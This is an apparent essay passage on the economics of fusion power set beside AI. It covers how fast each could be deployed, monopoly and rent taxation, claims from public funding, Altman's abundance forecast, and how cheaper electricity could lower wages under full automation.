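An AI model is cheap to copy, but each fusion plant needs its own magnets, steel and building crew. The world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a 400 MW plant would supply about three, so replacing all of today's electricity would take about 10,000 plants, or 28 years of finishing one a day. Fission peaked at about 17% of the world's electricity about four decades after the first power plants, whereas ChatGPT reached about a billion users in less than four years.

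Fusion is harder than AI both to give away and to monopolise. A company with the best design could not supply the world before its rivals had time to catch up, and dissatisfied customers could still buy solar or gas power. A lead in AI may let a developer improve its models faster, but owning the first fusion plant does much less to speed up the second.

A finished fusion plant can't move to a country with lower taxes, so a government could tax its economic rents much as Norway taxes those from oil.

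The inheritance argument fits fusion better than AI in one respect. Governments paid for most fusion research for decades. Commonwealth Fusion Systems grew out of MIT, whose fusion experiments depended on federal money, and Slough continued working on Helion's basic idea with small contracts from NASA and the Air Force. Taxpayers can therefore claim to have funded the research that led to these particular companies, which is more specific than a claim to all human knowledge.

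### Abundant intelligence and abundant energy

Altman presents AI and fusion as part of one plan. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also wrote that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. If he is right, whoever owns cheap power will control much of the cost of AI.

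On its own, fusion would probably have little effect on how income is divided between workers and owners. Americans spend about $500 billion a year on electricity, so even free electricity would directly save them less than 2% of GDP. It would also make new things affordable, such as turning seawater into drinking water on a large scale. Coal miners and gas workers would lose jobs, but fusion would not automate work such as writing contracts or answering customers' calls. Factories with cheaper power could expand and hire more people, so wages would probably rise slightly.

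Cheaper power could lower wages once machines can do a worker's job. In Korinek's model of full automation, a machine that does an hour of work for $5 keeps the wage for that work from rising above $5 an hour. If $1 of the machine's cost is electricity and fusion halves the price of electricity, the machine costs $4.50 an hour and the most a person can earn for the same work falls by 10%. The goods the machine makes also get cheaper, but a worker who spends most of their income on rent may not save enough to make up for the lower wage.
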